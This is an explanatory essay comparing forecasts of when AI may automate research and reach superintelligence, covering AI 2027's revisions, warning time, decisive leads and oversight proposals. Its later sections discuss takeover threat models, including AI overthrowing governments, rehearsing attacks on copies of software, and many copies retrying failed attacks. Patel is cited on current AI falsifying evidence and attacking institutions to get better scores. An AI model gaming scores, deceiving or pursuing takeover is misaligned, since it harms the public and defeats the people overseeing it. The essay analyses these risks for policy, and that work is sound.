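The dated forecasts below come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (The Long Game), *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) and a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted in November. Narayanan's position comes from a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), and LeCun's comes from *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026).

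| Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | A high return to research |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Transfer from AI research to other fields |
| Hassabis | Human-level AI in 2028 or 2029 | Better memory, reasoning and continuous learning |
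| Erdil | About 20% chance of an explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Doubt that the loop can run for long on fixed resources |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of adaptation, unless self-improvement causes a sudden break | Slow change in organisations |
| LeCun | Language models will never reach human level | Learning from the physical world |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI could leave people as far behind as people left chimpanzees | No ceiling near the human level |
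| Chollet | Ever smaller gains from improving intelligence | A ceiling not far above smart people |

The last three rows are mainly about how far AI can go, or by what route, rather than when. The dates in the other rows refer to different events. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis's standard is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he would test it by asking whether it could work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911. An AI system could reach Lifland and colleagues' first milestone, taking over AI research, and still fail that test.

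Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, who led the writing of AI 2027, disagree mostly about returns to research, or how far the self-improvement loop could run on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks the loop would probably speed up progress enormously, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect the loop to continue through many tenfold improvements. He gives that a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Both think a serious plan is needed even at the lower estimate.

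Some of these positions are easy to predict from a view of intelligence. Chollet doubts runaway intelligence as a direct result of his optimality bound. LeCun also argues from adaptation. He says language models succeed because "language is easy", and that AI must be able to predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world before it can match people. But his arguments imply only that the current approach is wrong. He left Meta to start a company that pursues a different one, and he expects it to bring the next revolution in AI.

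Elsewhere, the connection between a view of intelligence and a forecast is weak. Kahn reports that a month after their dispute over general intelligence, LeCun and Hassabis both said that today's language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. Hassabis then thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and estimated five to ten years. By October he had shortened that to two or three years without adopting a new theory of intelligence. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, and says he has admitted using urgent language partly to get governments to pay attention.

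Shane Legg helped devise a single scale for all minds, but *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote, calls sustained acceleration a strong assumption. On the other side, Lambert and Hoel doubt that superintelligence is coming, though Hoel expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime. Patel accepts much of the adaptation theorists' description of present AI, and says in his reply to critics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he has one of the shorter forecasts in the table, because he expects general learning methods to remove that weakness.

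### AI 2027 and its revisions

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI agents automate programming and then AI research during 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. The year was never a firm prediction, and Kokotajlo has since written that the team's estimates were already somewhat later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

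Around the start of 2026, the team moved its forecast dates later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that the team now expected autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, the team moved its dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that AI was managing longer programming tasks sooner than either had expected.

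In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method that relies on how much AI speeds up programmers. It is simple enough to do by hand. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as follows:

1. AI makes programmers twice as fast, so the gain over working without it is 1.
2. An automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19.
3. The gain doubles every five months.

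Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027. Nobody measures this growth rate well, and small differences in it can move the forecast by half a year.

The August update also corrected how the model handled takeoff. Earlier versions assumed that better algorithms improved AI immediately, but a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most of them. Including this delay, a version of Ord's generation time, made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead separately allowed a 25 percent chance that unknown delays would make takeoff last at least six months. The team judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027.

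METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts again. They calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. According to Zvi, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

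Such a surprise justifies changing a forecast, but it is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. Their largest source of evidence was METR's heavily redacted report on one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. If OpenAI's experience is more typical, the August forecasts may prove more accurate than the November ones.

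Through all these revisions, the team kept much the same view of what intelligence is, but moved its forecast dates as measurements of programming and research speed changed.

### How much warning would there be?

In the invented forecast above, AI takes 1.8 years to go from twice to ten times the human level in other work. With half the return to research, it takes six years. A government that waited to act until AI was clearly better than people would have time to pass and enforce a law in the second case, but might not in the first.

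Weak transfer makes the danger smaller but harder to see. If AI became a hundred times better at AI research and only 58 percent better elsewhere, outsiders who watched ordinary jobs would miss most of the change, because the clearest signs would be inside AI companies.

Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a faster loop leaves the company less time to find out whether a model is safe before that model starts building the next one. Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft, and monitoring of everything that happens in its AI development, by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it had not reached that rate. METR's best guess is that it was already close to it in October.

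Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, thinks the warning might fail altogether. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks companies' risk assessments would probably not detect the loss of control until it was too late. Mother Jones points out that few people expect a disaster within months, even among those who worry about AI takeover. Most of them think the worst risks are a few years away.

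### Could one developer gain a decisive lead?

The return to research also determines how much a short lead matters, because a lead that hardly matters in a slow takeoff could be decisive in a fast one. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader on the same curve. Under the starting assumptions, the rival is at 50 times the human level in other work when the leader reaches 100 times. With half the return, and so a slower takeoff, the rival is at 98 times.

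Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo polled an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead the first company to fully automate its research would be. The typical answer was three months, and the audience thought the company would give up only one month of that lead to work more safely. A show of hands is a crude survey, but a month is very little time to fix a serious problem with a superhuman system.

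InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and others. They warn that a small lead could become decisive for a company or a state, and that this prospect alone could start an international conflict, because a rival might act before it fell too far behind. They also say that scarce hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion.

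Theft could quickly erase a lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. That would make it harder for one company to dominate, but also for a careful company to slow down, since someone less careful might continue its work. Christiano has the same worry.

If Reed is right that broad ability requires long practice in the real economy, the leading AI company would need customers, factories and time, and could not keep its progress secret for long. But the company with the most customers would collect the most experience, so slow learning could still lead to a monopoly, though regulators would have years of warning.

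### Does better reasoning give power?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mother Jones, expects the systems produced by a self-improvement loop to invent new weapons quickly and overpower humanity very easily. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Thompson presents the opposing case that practice on tasks a computer can check may not make a model superhuman at winning wars or running organisations.

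Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. A lot of the error in predicting war and politics is irreducible, so no amount of reasoning would let a machine foresee a whole campaign. A plan with ten steps that must all succeed, each with a 90 percent chance, works only 35 percent of the time.

However, power does not always require predicting the distant future. A machine that could break into almost any computer would have a great deal of power even if it forecast elections no better than a superforecaster. It could also prepare a fallback for each step of a plan, so that the plan survives surprises. Limits on prediction offer the most protection when an attacker gets one chance and has to act through people or institutions it cannot control, and much less when a machine can rehearse the attack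 beforehand, as it can on copies of widely used software.

Designing a new weapon may take mainly thought, but building and testing it takes materials and experiments. Redwood Research quotes a description of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic has predicted, in which AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed but may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Anyone who expects a machine to overpower humanity soon after it becomes superintelligent has to explain how it would shorten those waits or do without the experiments.

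### Danger without better reasoning

If Chollet is right and machines never reason much better than a smart person, they could still be dangerous because they are fast, numerous and easy to copy. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years as AI takes over the work. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says AI already works at about ten times human speed and never has to stop. A 168-hour week at that speed equals 42 ordinary 40-hour weeks, so a hundred thousand such workers would do as much as about four million people of similar intelligence.

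Running many copies of a model also makes it more likely that a plan that usually fails will succeed at least once, even without any advance in reasoning. If an attack has a 3 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Copies of one model would not be fully independent, though, since they would tend to make the same mistakes, and early failures might alert the defenders.

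According to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel considers an AI takeover "very plausible" if AI systems surpass humanity in population, speed and intelligence while remaining as willing as they are now to falsify evidence and attack institutions to get a better score. Much of this worry would hold even if the systems surpassed humanity only in population and speed. The danger would then depend on their aims, since four million workers with one hostile aim are closer to an army than to an economy of workers with different aims. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how reassuring it is that today's AI mostly seems to treat people well.

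Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that catastrophic risk does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. If AI keeps improving at the same steady pace, he expects it to become superhuman in most fields before long. Smith is also sceptical of slowing AI down. If AI would otherwise reach a threshold in 2032 that triggers an explosion, halving the rate of progress would only postpone it to about 2037.

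Narayanan thinks slow adoption gives society much more time than AI's capabilities suggest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after they had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and retrained their workers, which took forty years. AI as Normal Technology predicts a similar delay for AI, and says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a similar argument when AI 2027's dates slipped, telling reporters that the enormous inertia of the real world will hold back any complete change in society, according to Antena 3.

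This is a good reason to expect employment to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect safety from attack. A company has to reorganise before it benefits from AI, while a criminal or a rogue system needs only one victim who has not yet adapted. Uneven progress is a similarly weak reason to expect safety, because AI could become dangerous at hacking years before it could manage a hospital.

Even so, five extra years would be more useful than Smith allows if people used them well. Institutions could learn from smaller accidents and fix security failures before the systems became much stronger. Outside inspectors could also gain a right of access, whereas their access now depends on each company's policy, according to Mother Jones. In the paper that InfoCom describes, Hinton and his co-authors call for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, and limits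 on how fast capabilities may grow. They want governments to prepare these controls before an acceleration begins, because there may be only months to act afterwards.
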